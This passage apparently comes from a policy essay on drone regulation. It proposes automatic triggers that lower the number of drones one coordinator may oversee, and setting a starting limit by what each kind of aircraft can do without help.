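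Agreeing on the triggers in advance would help. The ceiling could drop automatically when a warning system fails, when waits pass a set limit, or for the first weeks after a major software change. Some reductions would last an hour and others a month. Air traffic managers already treat a sector's threshold as an alert that they need to make a decision. A regulator could set a similar alert just below the legal ceiling, so that companies hold back launches before they exceed it.

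The method still needs a starting number, and there is little evidence for choosing it. A limit of five drones per coordinator may be too cautious for aircraft that detect their own faults and can always land without help, and too high for aircraft that rely on the coordinator to spot a helicopter. A regulator could set a different starting number for each kind. This would bring back some case-by-case judgement, but about what the aircraft can do without help, which a company can test before its first commercial flight.
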